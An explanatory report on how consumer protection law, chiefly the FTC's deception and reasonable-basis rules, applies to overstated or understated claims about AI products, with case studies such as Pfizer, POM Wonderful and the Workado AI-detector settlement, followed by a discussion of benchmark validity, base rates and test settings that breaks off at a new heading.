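# Regulating overstated and understated claims about what AI products can do

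## What counts as a claim about an AI product, and who polices it

Regulators can act when companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) make misleading statements about what their products can do. Most of the law they use is older than the technology. In the United States, the central provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, enforces it against sellers of all kinds of products, including mouthwash, tractors, and software. Britain and the European Union have their own consumer laws, and a handful of newer statutes deal only with the most powerful AI models.

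A statement about AI can mislead by overstating or understating what a product can do. A software firm that wants sales might tell employers that its tool picks the best job applicant 95% of the time, although the firm has never measured this. The developer of a general-purpose model might announce that the model cannot find and exploit unknown flaws in software, although the developer's own testers have watched it do so. The developer may want to release the model without paying for extra safeguards.

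Employers, and perhaps investors, rely on the software firm's figure. If it is false, an employer who buys the tool wastes money, a rival with honest figures loses the sale, and the tool turns away good applicants who never saw the advertisement. The audience for the developer's assurance includes customers deciding what to connect the model to and officials deciding whether to step in. If the assurance is false, much of the harm may fall on people who never heard it, such as the patients of a hospital whose network an attacker breaks into with the model's help. Consumer law developed around buyers who hear a claim and pay for a product, so it fits the software firm well but the developer only in part.

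### Kinds of claim

A capability claim states what an AI product can or cannot do, such as "This model cannot write a working computer virus." Regulators and lawyers call it AI washing when sellers exaggerate or invent the AI in a product or what that AI can do. A safety claim states that a product is safe, that its risks are low or that its safeguards work, such as "This model adds little to the risk of cyberattack." A safety claim needs more evidence than a capability claim because risk also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards hold. Developers often base safety claims on capability claims, so a mistake about what the model can do also affects the safety claim. Such mistakes matter most for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm.

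Many claims of both kinds appear outside advertisements. Developers announce new models with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems. They also publish system cards, which are reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Some have committed to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. A developer that says its model falls below a threshold is making a claim about the model's capability and giving its reason for not taking those steps.

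Claims can be express or implied. In the FTC's advertising FAQ, an invented mouthwash ad that says "prevents colds" makes an express claim, while one that says "kills the germs that cause colds" implies the same thing, and the seller needs proof for either. With AI, the plainest express claim is often the label. *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, gives "AI-powered" as an example of a literally false claim when the product contains no AI. A promotional video can imply a claim. If an assistant responds instantly on screen, viewers will expect that speed at home, whether or not the narrator mentions it. *AI Washing and the Law*, from BBB National Programs, which runs the main American advertising self-regulator, includes a warning that such demonstrations can exaggerate capabilities without any false words.

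How far regulators may go in reading implied claims into AI marketing is still disputed. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies have for years marketed their systems, expressly and by implication, as giving the best answer that technical and resource limits allow, so a company deceives users if it deliberately puts another aim ahead of accuracy without telling them. The proposed statement does not target ordinary errors caused by a model's limitations.

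Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, objects that the FTC must find such a representation rather than assume it. Where the meaning of the marketing is not evident, the agency needs outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand it. The FTC's (1983) policy statement on deception, still the basic text on the subject, gives that objection some support, but it also allows the agency to infer many implied claims from the advertisement itself, without a survey. The outcome would seem to depend largely on how plainly a particular company's marketing promises the best possible answer, which may differ between companies.

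An objective claim is one that evidence could confirm or refute, like the software firm's 95%. American law requires sellers to have a reasonable basis for such a claim before they make it. Puffery is vague praise that no reasonable buyer takes as fact, and it needs no evidence. "The smartest assistant you will ever meet" is probably puffery. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Advertising Basics* lists at least two forms that American courts recognise: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on it, and a general claim of superiority too vague to be more than opinion.

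Whether a boast needs proof depends on more than its wording. Loeb & Loeb's *Puffery or Not* (2026) describes many self-regulatory decisions on variations of "world's best", some of which needed proof while others did not. The FTC once refused to accept "electronic miracle" as puffery for a television antenna because, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase added to the impression that the antenna was superior. In Britain, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA)'s guidance, *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, leaves room for AI sellers to boast about something as vague as "productivity". A promise to save each employee five hours a week would need proof, because it can be measured.

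Developers' statements about risk are often phrased as opinions, such as "we believe the model is safe to release." Under the FTC's 1983 statement, an opinion can still be challenged if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misrepresents the basis for it. The FTC added that it would generally treat an expert's opinion as a representation of fact, because consumers can ordinarily rely on experts. This probably covers a developer's opinion of a model it trained, since few speakers are better qualified to be considered experts on that model.

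### The test for deception

The 1983 statement condensed decades of decisions into a three-part test. First, a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the agency judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

On the first part, the FTC need not show that anyone was deceived or that the seller meant to deceive. It looks at the net impression of the whole advertisement. Accurate text may not correct a false headline, and fine print often fails to correct the impression given by larger type. A chatbot company that promised "accurate legal answers" on its home page could not count on a line in its terms of service saying that answers may be wrong.

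The reasonable consumer test limits the rule, so an advertiser is not liable for misleading the few people who think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an example the FTC took from one of its 1963 decisions. But a reading can be reasonable even if only a significant minority shares it. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Where the seller aims at a particular group, the agency asks how an ordinary member of that group would respond, so it reads a drug advertisement for doctors differently from one for the terminally ill. The audience matters for benchmark scores too, because a machine learning engineer who sees "90%" on a coding benchmark knows that the figure covers a fixed set of exercises, while a small business owner may take it to mean that the product will get nine jobs in ten right.

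Materiality is seldom hard to show. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, because a company is unlikely to pay to advertise something that doesn't matter to buyers. It presumes the same of information about a product's safety, efficacy or cost. The FTC also doesn't require buyers' preferences to be reasonable, so a customer who wants software with AI in it for no good reason is still deceived if it has none. When the agency does need proof of materiality, it can point to a higher price for the version with the advertised feature.

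Not every claim that meets the test will lead to a case. When a product is inexpensive, often bought and easy to judge, sellers who want repeat business have little reason to lie, so the FTC said it would look closely before acting. In its FAQ, the FTC says it pays most attention to claims about health and safety and claims that consumers would have trouble evaluating for themselves. Anyone can judge a chatbot's birthday poem, but few customers can check how often a screening tool misses a tumour or whether a model's safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

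### Half-truths and silence

A company can play down a danger without saying anything false, so the rules on omissions matter as much here as the rules on statements. The fullest account of the rules on omissions comes from a dispute over International Harvester's tractors, reported in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1984). When the tractors' fuel tanks were hot, they could shoot out a geyser of petrol if the driver loosened the cap. The company knew of the problem for many years before it effectively warned its customers in 1980.

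The Commission held that silence can deceive in two situations. One is the half-truth, where the seller makes a claim but omits the qualification that would keep it from misleading. Advertisements for the tonic Geritol offered it as a cure for tiredness without mentioning that most tiredness has causes the tonic does not treat. An AI developer would be telling a half-truth if it reported that its model failed a hacking test but omitted that the same model passed once testers gave it ordinary software tools.

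The other situation is silence when the circumstances already imply a claim. Anyone who offers a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for its intended use and free of gross safety hazards. The Commission gave the example of a new economy car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour. Buyers assume that any car can do 55, so the seller would have to disclose the lower limit.

A pure omission, as the Commission called it, occurs when a seller says nothing on a subject and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. Pure omissions do not count as deceptive. The FTC reasoned that consumers may hold many mistaken beliefs, and that a duty to correct them all would fill every advertisement with disclaimers. It treated Harvester's silence about its tractors as a pure omission. Harvester had made about 1.3 million of them, and over more than forty years twelve were known to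 have been in geysering accidents that injured someone. At that rate the tractors were still reasonably fit for use, so the company's silence implied nothing false.

Harvester still lost under the other half of Section 5, which bans unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. One person had died and eleven had suffered burns. Farmers knew that loosening a hot fuel cap was poor practice, but not that it could drench them in burning petrol. An effective warning campaign had cost about $2.8 million, which the Commission considered small compared with the injuries that a warning could have prevented.

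This reasoning is hard to apply to AI. The Commission could measure the danger from forty years of accidents, and it noted that without such experience it would turn to the most probative indirect evidence available. A newly released model has no accident record, so the indirect evidence would have to come largely from tests, and the developer usually holds most of the results. Deception under Section 5 also depends on a claim's effect on a consumer's choice, and a false assurance that a developer gives privately to a government official affects no purchase.

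### The enforcers and their powers

No US authority checks ordinary advertising claims before they appear, and the FTC tells companies that its staff cannot clear advertisements in advance. Which body enforces the law afterwards depends largely on who heard the claim.

| Enforcer | Whom it mainly protects | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | US consumers, including small businesses as buyers | Orders to stop the claim and hold evidence for future ones; refunds and penalties through the courts, under conditions |
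| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Investors | Penalties, repayment of unlawful gains, bars on serving as a company officer or director |
| State attorneys general | Residents of their state | Court orders, penalties and restitution under state law |
| Advertising self-regulators: the National Advertising Division (NAD) in the US, the ASA in Britain | Consumers and honest competitors | No fines; decisions that an advertiser should change or drop a claim, publicity, referral to a public authority |
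| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain | UK consumers | Orders, refunds and fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |
| National consumer authorities and the European Commission, EU | Consumers and, under the EU's AI Act, the wider public | Orders and fines, including fines on providers of general-purpose AI models |

One statement can concern several of these bodies, as when a company repeats an inflated accuracy figure to customers and shareholders. The standards also differ. Some state laws judge a claim by its effect on an "ignorant, unthinking and credulous" consumer, according to Chambers and Partners' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025), which makes deception easier to establish than under the FTC's test. Competitors can also sue for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. Troutman Pepper Locke points out that when a claim is literally false, the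 court may presume that it deceived consumers, which spares the competitor the cost of a survey.

When the FTC investigates possible deception, it usually compels companies to provide information by issuing a civil investigative demand. Like a subpoena, a demand can require documents and testimony, but it can also require written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). An AI company might have to explain how it arrived at an accuracy figure, for example. The recipient can ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce it. A demand is not an accusation, and the public often never learns of one, because the FTC ordinarily keeps investigations confidential unless the company has disclosed them.

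If the Commission finds "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint setting out its allegations. The company can fight the complaint before an administrative law judge, with appeals to the full Commission and then to a federal court, or it can settle by agreeing to a consent order. A company that settles accepts binding terms and gives up its right to judicial review, usually without admitting liability. The Commission then takes public comments, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make the order final. A consent order therefore shows what the agency alleged and what the company agreed to do, but it does not establish that the allegations were true.

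A first deceptive claim under Section 5 does not normally bring a fine by itself. Once a company is under an order, each violation can bring a civil penalty, at a 2025 rate of $53,088 per advertisement per day. To win refunds for consumers after an administrative order, the FTC must persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency can also seek penalties from other companies that knowingly copy a practice it has already condemned, but only if it condemned the practice in a litigated decision rather than a settlement.

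## The rule that evidence must come before the claim

The requirement of a reasonable basis dates from 1972, when the FTC decided a case against the drug company Pfizer over Un-Burn, a sunburn remedy. Pfizer claimed in television advertisements that Un-Burn "actually anesthetizes nerves" and stops sunburn pain fast. It had not tested either claim on people. It had injected the product into guinea pigs and searched the medical literature on the two active ingredients, which doctors had used on sunburn for at least fifty years. It had also checked that its claims went no further than its competitors' claims.

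The FTC's staff lawyers argued that the advertisements deceived viewers by implying that Pfizer had run well-controlled scientific tests, and that making such claims without those tests was unfair. The Commission rejected the deception charge because it did not think the advertisements could reasonably carry that implication. On the unfairness charge, it adopted a more flexible rule than its lawyers wanted. In its opinion, which Shaheen, Mudge and Russell reprint in *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation?* (2010), the Commission held that making an affirmative claim about a product without a reasonable basis is unfair. A scientific test is one of several possible bases.

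The Commission's reasons were mostly economic. Buyers often have no practical way to check a claim before they pay, and testing it may cost more than the product. The manufacturer has the equipment and expertise to test the claim once for all of them. If it doesn't, each customer risks money on a claim that nobody has good grounds to believe, and competitors may lose sales because of it.

This reasoning also explains why the evidence has to come first. After the FTC issued its complaint, Pfizer commissioned a controlled test on people, and the hearing examiner thought the results showed that Un-Burn probably worked. The Commission held that this was no defence, because a seller must have its evidence, and rely on it, before making the claim. A seller who makes a claim without evidence exposes its customers to the same risk even if the claim turns out to be true.

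The Commission still found the record inconclusive and dismissed the complaint against Pfizer. The staff lawyers had insisted that only scientific tests would suffice, so they had not shown that the medical literature and doctors' experience were inadequate. The Commission remarked that a written report, made in good faith before the launch and clear about the evidence for each claim, would have done much to show a reasonable basis. It gave no weight to competitors making the same claims for products with similar ingredients, though it said that a valid test of a similar product might have helped if Pfizer had known of it and verified it. A company that builds an AI product on another developer's model should probably verify that developer's tests before repeating its claims.

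Cas Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, remembered it as a lasting shift in the burden of proof. The FTC no longer had to show that a claim was false if it could show that the seller lacked adequate support. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), a note in the *Duke Law Journal*, traces the idea to a 1963 case about an "unsinkable" swimming aid, in which the Commission suggested that a seller should make reasonable inquiries before making a claim that could injure someone if it were false. The Pfizer decision extended the duty to claims that might only cost buyers money.

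Over the next decade the FTC came to treat unsupported claims as deceptive as well as unfair. The FTC (1984) set out the settled doctrine in a policy statement appended to its Thompson Medical decision. Under the statement, an objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. If the software firm advertises its 95% figure without measuring it, that implied claim is false even if the figure turns out to be right. The FTC considers the implied claim material because buyers would be less likely to rely on the figure if they knew the firm had no basis for it.

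### How much evidence is enough

The Pfizer opinion listed five considerations that affect how much evidence a seller needs, including how heavily consumers rely on the claim. The 1984 statement lists six: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of substantiation, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. These six apply when the advertisement doesn't indicate how much support the seller has.

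Suppose a company that sells an AI for writing advertising slogans promises "ten slogans in under a minute". Another company, which sells hospitals an AI for summarising patient records, promises that each summary "includes every drug allergy in the record".

| Factor | Slogan writer | Record summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Speed, which buyers can check the first time they use it | Completeness on a matter of health, which buyers can check only by reading the full records |
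| Product | A writing aid whose output someone reads before using it | A clinical tool that doctors may consult instead of the record |
| Consequences if false | A few wasted minutes and perhaps a small subscription | A patient may receive a drug that causes a fatal reaction |
| Benefits if true | A little time saved | Hours of doctors' time saved, and perhaps allergies caught that a hurried reader would miss |
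| Cost of substantiation | Almost nothing | Substantial, because clinicians must compare many summaries with full records |
| What experts think reasonable | Probably some timed runs on typical requests | Probably a planned study, with qualified reviewers and records from hospitals like the buyers' |

A few dozen timed runs would probably be enough for the slogan writer. The summariser needs much more, mainly because a false claim could kill someone and doctors would have trouble spotting the error. The benefits and the cost are reasons to require less evidence, since doctors might never hear about a tool that works if the FTC demanded evidence that no company could afford. But they affect the kind of study more than the need for one. The company's claim is about what is in the summary, so reviewers can test it against existing records. The company would have to follow patients for years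 only if it also claimed that their health improved.

A change in the claim can matter as much as a change in the product. If the first company promised slogans that "raise sales by 20%", timed runs would not support the claim. The company would need to compare campaigns that used its slogans with similar campaigns that didn't, because sales can rise for many other reasons.

The six factors can lead to a demanding standard. When the FTC applied them to Thompson Medical's claims that its cream Aspercreme relieved minor arthritis pain, it concluded that the claims needed two well-controlled clinical tests. The cream contained no aspirin, and the FTC's order, summarised in its *In the Matter of Thompson Medical Company, Inc* (1984), also required broadcast advertisements to include an explicit disclaimer about aspirin. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, Thompson objected that the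 FTC had previously required two clinical tests only for products advertised as medically proven. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C* (1986), so a company can't assume that it will need less evidence just because its advertisements don't mention any.

### "Tests show" and other references to evidence

A company that mentions evidence must have at least as much as it advertises. In *POM Wonderful, LLC, et al. v. Federal Trade Commission*, a decision of the same appeals court, Srinivasan (2015) explains how the FTC applies this rule. An efficacy claim says that a product works, and the six factors determine how much support it needs. An establishment claim says or suggests that science has shown that the product works. If the claim names a particular kind of evidence, the seller must have exactly that kind. If it is more general, like "medically proven",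 the seller must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community.

The slogan company could therefore need more evidence than it would under the six factors alone. If it advertised that "a study of 1,000 small businesses" had found its tool faster than a human copywriter, it would need that study, however trivial the subject. If the record summariser's website called the product "clinically validated", the FTC would ask what evidence clinicians and researchers require to consider such a tool validated.

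A seller can mention research without making an establishment claim, for example by describing a study in enough detail for readers to judge it for themselves. But cautious adjectives may not be enough. POM Wonderful, which sold pomegranate juice and supplements, called some of its results "promising" or "preliminary" in a magazine advertisement that also boasted of $34 million in medical research. The FTC concluded that a significant minority of reasonable consumers would still take the advertisement to mean that the products could treat or prevent disease, and the court saw no reason to disagree.

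Sellers also need evidence for what their advertisements imply. The FTC acknowledged in 1984 that a firm is unlikely to have evidence for a claim it doesn't think it is making. It still expects firms to notice the reasonable interpretations of their advertisements and to have evidence for them in advance, but it promised to challenge only interpretations that are reasonable. Suppose the summariser's promotional video shows a doctor glancing at a summary and then prescribing a drug. A hospital might reasonably conclude that doctors can prescribe safely without opening the full record, so the company would need evidence for that as well as for the claim about allergies.

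### Evidence gathered after the claim

The 1984 statement allows the FTC, at its discretion, to consider later evidence for three purposes. One is deciding whether a case is worth bringing. If the software firm later runs a sound test and finds that its tool does pick the best applicant 95% of the time, the firm has still broken the law, but the FTC says that a complaint is often inappropriate in such cases.

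Later evidence can also help the FTC judge the evidence the firm already had. Suppose the firm had tested its tool on 200 applicants before the launch, and critics said the sample was too small. If a test on 5,000 applicants then produced the same result, it would suggest that the small sample had made no practical difference. A firm that had tested nothing could not rely on the larger test, because the FTC does not let advertisers replace missing or inadequate evidence with entirely new evidence.

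If evidence gathered after the claim was made suggests that the claim is true, the FTC may write a narrower order at the end of the case than it otherwise would.

These restrictions apply only when the charge is that the seller lacked substantiation. If the FTC alleges that the claim is false, it doesn't matter when the evidence was gathered. Advertising first and testing later is therefore risky, because a good result will not cure the original violation and a bad one could help the FTC prove a second charge of falsity.

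### Scientific evidence and the POM Wonderful case

For claims about health, safety or how well a product works, the FTC has generally asked for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The FTC (2016) defines this as tests, analyses, research or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. Which tests are adequate depends on the experts in the field, because the definition doesn't prescribe a particular kind. For the record summariser, those experts might include both doctors and specialists in software testing. The FTC has used a similar standard in orders about AI, including its order against Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text.

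The standard is flexible, and that has sometimes worked against the FTC. Shaheen and colleagues describe the agency's case against Lane Labs, a supplement company already under an order to have evidence that met the standard for its claims. The FTC's experts objected that some of the company's studies had too few participants, and that others used rats or measured bone density when the advertised benefit was fewer fractures. The company's experts disagreed. In 2009 a federal judge declined to find a violation because he saw the dispute as a difference of opinion between credible experts, but an appeals court later told him to reconsider each claim separately.

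The FTC responded by seeking more precise orders. In 2010 it reached settlements with Iovate and Nestlé that required at least two human clinical studies, by different researchers working independently, for certain claims about weight loss and children's illnesses. It then took a similar approach to POM, which had advertised that its products could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. After an administrative trial and appeal, the Commission found many of the advertisements deceptive. It ordered the company not to claim that any food, drug or supplement treats or prevents a disease unless the company had at least two randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to the product or to a comparison group.

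The appeals court agreed that POM needed at least one such trial. Experts in the relevant fields had testified that without one, researchers could not show that the juice itself had caused an improvement. For example, POM's advertisements about prostate cancer relied on a study in which a marker of tumour growth slowed in men who drank the juice, but the men had all been treated for cancer and the study had no comparison group. The study's lead researcher noted that the marker commonly slows after surgery or radiation, whether or not the patient drinks pomegranate juice.

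But the court struck down the requirement of two trials for every disease claim. The First Amendment allows the government to ban misleading advertising, but it requires a reasonable fit between a restriction and the deception it targets. Srinivasan imagined a supplement backed by one large, nearly perfect trial that every expert considered conclusive. The order would have kept the company from telling consumers plainly about the result. The FTC's own experts had said two trials were necessary for the heart disease claims, while one could be enough for the other two conditions. The court left the agency free to require two trials in a future case if it could justify them.

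In 2016 the FTC cited the POM ruling as support for requiring well-designed human trials for disease claims. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015), a free-market legal group, stressed that the court had seen value in less rigorous studies and might be reluctant to require randomised trials for claims about general health. These readings are largely compatible, because the FTC had not asked for such trials to support POM's general health claims. The decision sets no particular test for AI products, but it suggests that the FTC would need expert evidence about the claim in question and should be wary of requiring a fixed number of tests for every claim a company might make.

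### Does the rule punish true statements?

Critics have objected from the start that a company can break the law by saying something true. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* argues that Congress probably did not intend this when it gave the FTC power over unfair and deceptive practices in 1938. Senator Burton Wheeler, who co-wrote the law, told colleagues that the agency could ordinarily do nothing about a manufacturer who honestly believed his rayon was the best in the world. The rule is also hard to follow, according to the note, because an advertiser could weigh all the factors carefully and the FTC could then weigh them and reach the opposite conclusion.

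The cost of evidence can also put small companies at a disadvantage. A study that costs the same for every company is a much smaller burden for one with a million customers than for one with a hundred. If only large companies can afford the evidence, small ones may have to keep quiet about products that are just as good. Shaheen and colleagues think a strict standard does little harm when a claim is almost certainly false, such as "lose weight while you watch TV", but can discourage innovation and deprive consumers of useful information when a claim might well be true.

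Besides the economic case it made in Pfizer, the FTC can reply that cost is one of the six factors and that it often declines to pursue claims that prove to be true. Its main reply is that a company that can't afford strong evidence can make a weaker claim. When POM complained about the price of clinical trials, the court answered that the company could have advertised the research it had, as long as it made the limitations clear.

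This last reply seems to work fairly well for AI companies. A start-up that can't afford a study across several hospitals could say, "In 50 records from one hospital, our summaries included every drug allergy. We have not tested the product elsewhere." That claim is far cheaper to support than a promise about every record, and more useful to a hospital than saying nothing.

But qualifying a claim can be difficult. In its 2016 statement on homeopathic remedies, the FTC said that a seller might avoid deception by explaining that no scientific evidence shows the product works and that most modern medical experts reject the theory behind it. It warned that a brief disclaimer would probably fail, and that other positive statements could undo a good disclaimer. In POM, the court worried that the agency's approach left very little room for qualified claims about disease, even those backed by an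 excellent trial. Small companies are therefore safest with narrow, factual descriptions of what they tested.

### What the rule does not require

The reasonable basis rule requires a company to have support for what it says, but does not by itself require the company to say anything. A footnote in the Pfizer opinion limits the rule to advertising representations and does not address whether simply putting a product on sale implies that it is safe. The law on omissions covers only part of what the rule leaves out.

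The rule also doesn't require companies to publish their evidence. In the early 1970s the FTC sent public demands for evidence to whole industries at a time. In its 1984 statement, the FTC replaced these with private requests to individual companies because the public demands had cost a great deal and produced little. An employer who doubts the software firm's 95% figure has no right under this rule to see how the firm arrived at it.

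A company that makes a claim cannot rely on the favourable evidence and ignore the rest. For years POM advertised a 30% reduction in arterial plaque, based on a study of 19 patients, ten of whom drank the juice. Two larger studies, with 73 and 289 participants, had since found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo, but the advertisements mentioned neither. POM also promoted an erectile dysfunction trial by citing the results of a single survey question, and left out a validated questionnaire that showed no benefit from the juice. The Commission treated these omissions as part of the deception.

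The same reasoning would apply to a developer whose marketing says that its model cannot find unknown flaws in software. If its own testers had seen the model find some, the developer would have no reasonable basis for the claim. But if the marketing covered only the model's speed and price, the developer would need evidence only for those claims. The rule would not require it to disclose that the model can find such flaws, or to test whether it can. The rule may even give cautious companies a reason to say less about danger, since they might have to support every statement they make about it.

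## What a test result can and cannot support

The evidence behind a claim about an AI product is usually a test. Someone picks a set of tasks, runs one version of the product on them under particular settings, scores the answers, reduces the scores to a single figure and writes a sentence about that figure. Customers often see only that sentence. A mistake at any step can leave a company without a reasonable basis for its claim, even if it copied the number correctly from a real test.

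### The Workado case

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool that highlighted sentences that seemed AI-written. It advertised mainly to marketers, students and other writers, and from September 2023 it charged $49 a month for unlimited use. On its website, Workado promised to predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard had written a text. It also said that the detector had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

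According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway built the model inside Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then released it publicly. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, other text and a mixture, none of it used in training, and published all the results. Workado allegedly took its 98.3% figure from the academic results and ran no tests on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

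The alleged fault was applying a result about abstracts to advertisements and blog posts, and a result about ChatGPT to several other programs. The complaint does not suggest that the students ran their tests badly.

The two lower figures are easy to confuse. When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said accuracy on general-purpose content was "just 53 percent", and a senior official compared the product to a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the model detected. The share of all texts that it classified correctly was as high as 74.5%. Either figure contradicts the advertised 98%, but the FTC misdescribed a real figure in its press release, which is a milder version of the error it was alleging.

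Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order in August 2025. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) points out that the proposed settlement involved no payment. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Workado must have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its products detect AI-generated content, and must email its subscribers about the settlement. It must also keep detailed records of its tests, including:

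- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and measures
- where the test data came from and how much of each kind it contained
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
- the reasons for thinking that the data suits the product's expected uses
- any statistical analysis, including tables that break down right and wrong answers by type of text.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The agency declined, replying that a company's evidence may include independent tests but that the order already dealt adequately with the alleged conduct. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order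 omits this duty, so Workado must keep its evidence but does not have to show it to customers.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Even if Workado's 98% accuracy claim had been true for every kind of text, a teacher would still not know how far to trust a flag on a student's essay. That depends on the share of essays that are AI-written, which statisticians call the base rate.

Take 1,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written, and a detector that errs equally often on both kinds.

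| Accuracy on each kind of essay | AI-written essays flagged, out of 100 | Human essays flagged, out of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98 | 18 | 98 of 116, about 84% |
| 53% | 53 | 423 | 53 of 476, about 11% |

At 98% accuracy, roughly one accusation in six would be false. At 53%, nearly nine in ten would be. Human essays are so much more common than AI-written ones that even a modest error rate produces many false flags. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of AI-written texts that the detector catches and *f* the share of human texts that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged text is AI-written is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

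Workado's detector seems to have erred mostly by missing AI-written text, so the 53% row does not describe it. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from a single test with equal numbers of AI-written and human texts, the detector must have correctly identified about 96% of the human ones. In the teacher's pile, it would catch 53 AI-written essays and wrongly flag about 38 human-written ones, so about 58% of its flags would be correct.

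Overall accuracy can make a useless product look good. If 90% of the essays in a test were written by humans, a detector that labelled every essay as human would be 90% accurate but would miss every AI-written one. To make the accuracy figure informative, a seller needs to give both error rates and describe the mix of texts in the test.

### Whether the tasks match the claim

It is hard to tell whether a benchmark matches a claim about something as broad as "reasoning" or "fairness". Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure.

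For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading AI conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 27% drew on readily available questions, which can skew a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam designed to be taken without a calculator uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately well. The review did not cover companies' private tests.

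Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for the same problem in the scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems, and compared how the models ranked on the rest. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models similarly. Reasoning benchmarks did tend to produce similar rankings, but those rankings were about as similar to the ones from knowledge benchmarks, so a high "reasoning" score may reflect general ability more than reasoning. Benchmarks of bias, or of whether models refuse harmful requests, often ranked the models differently from other benchmarks on the same subject.

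One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, is about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. The model is asked who is strong, and the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model with a gender bias may answer "John", but so may a model that simply reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Since BBQ is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model, some claims about fairness may rest largely on evidence of good reasoning.

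Weak agreement between bias benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is bad, because "bias" may cover several separate faults and each benchmark could measure a different one. But a developer that relies on one such test has evidence about only one fault, and should describe that fault rather than claim that its model is unbiased.

Even well-chosen questions lose their value if they leak into a model's training text, because the model may then recall the answers instead of working them out. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes leakage more likely. Suppose a model can solve 75% of unfamiliar questions, but 40 of a test's 200 questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. It will score 80%. Adding more questions won't help if the same proportion has leaked. The developer needs questions that it has kept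 private or that were written after training ended.

### Settings and scoring

The same model can earn different scores under different conditions. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The rankings agreed well on ten shared benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement), but on four others the average was only 0.25. This is probably because those four benchmarks gave credit only for answers in exactly the right form, and HELM had shown the models worked examples before each question while Desai and colleagues had not. The comparison covered only three models, so the correlations are rough, but they suggest that changing the instructions can change how models rank.

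The number of attempts can matter even more. A coding assistant that solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time will score about 89% if the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the problem as solved when any of them works. The higher figure is useful to a customer who can check ten answers automatically and keep a good one, but it would badly mislead a customer who gets one answer and has to trust it. Settings can also make a score too low, which is one way tests miss dangerous capabilities.

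Benchmark results depend partly on how answers are scored. Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The clearest group was benchmarks in which another AI model graded free-text answers. A company that relies on an AI grader should therefore have people check a sample of the grades, because otherwise its claim may partly reflect the grader's biases.

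### How many tests are enough

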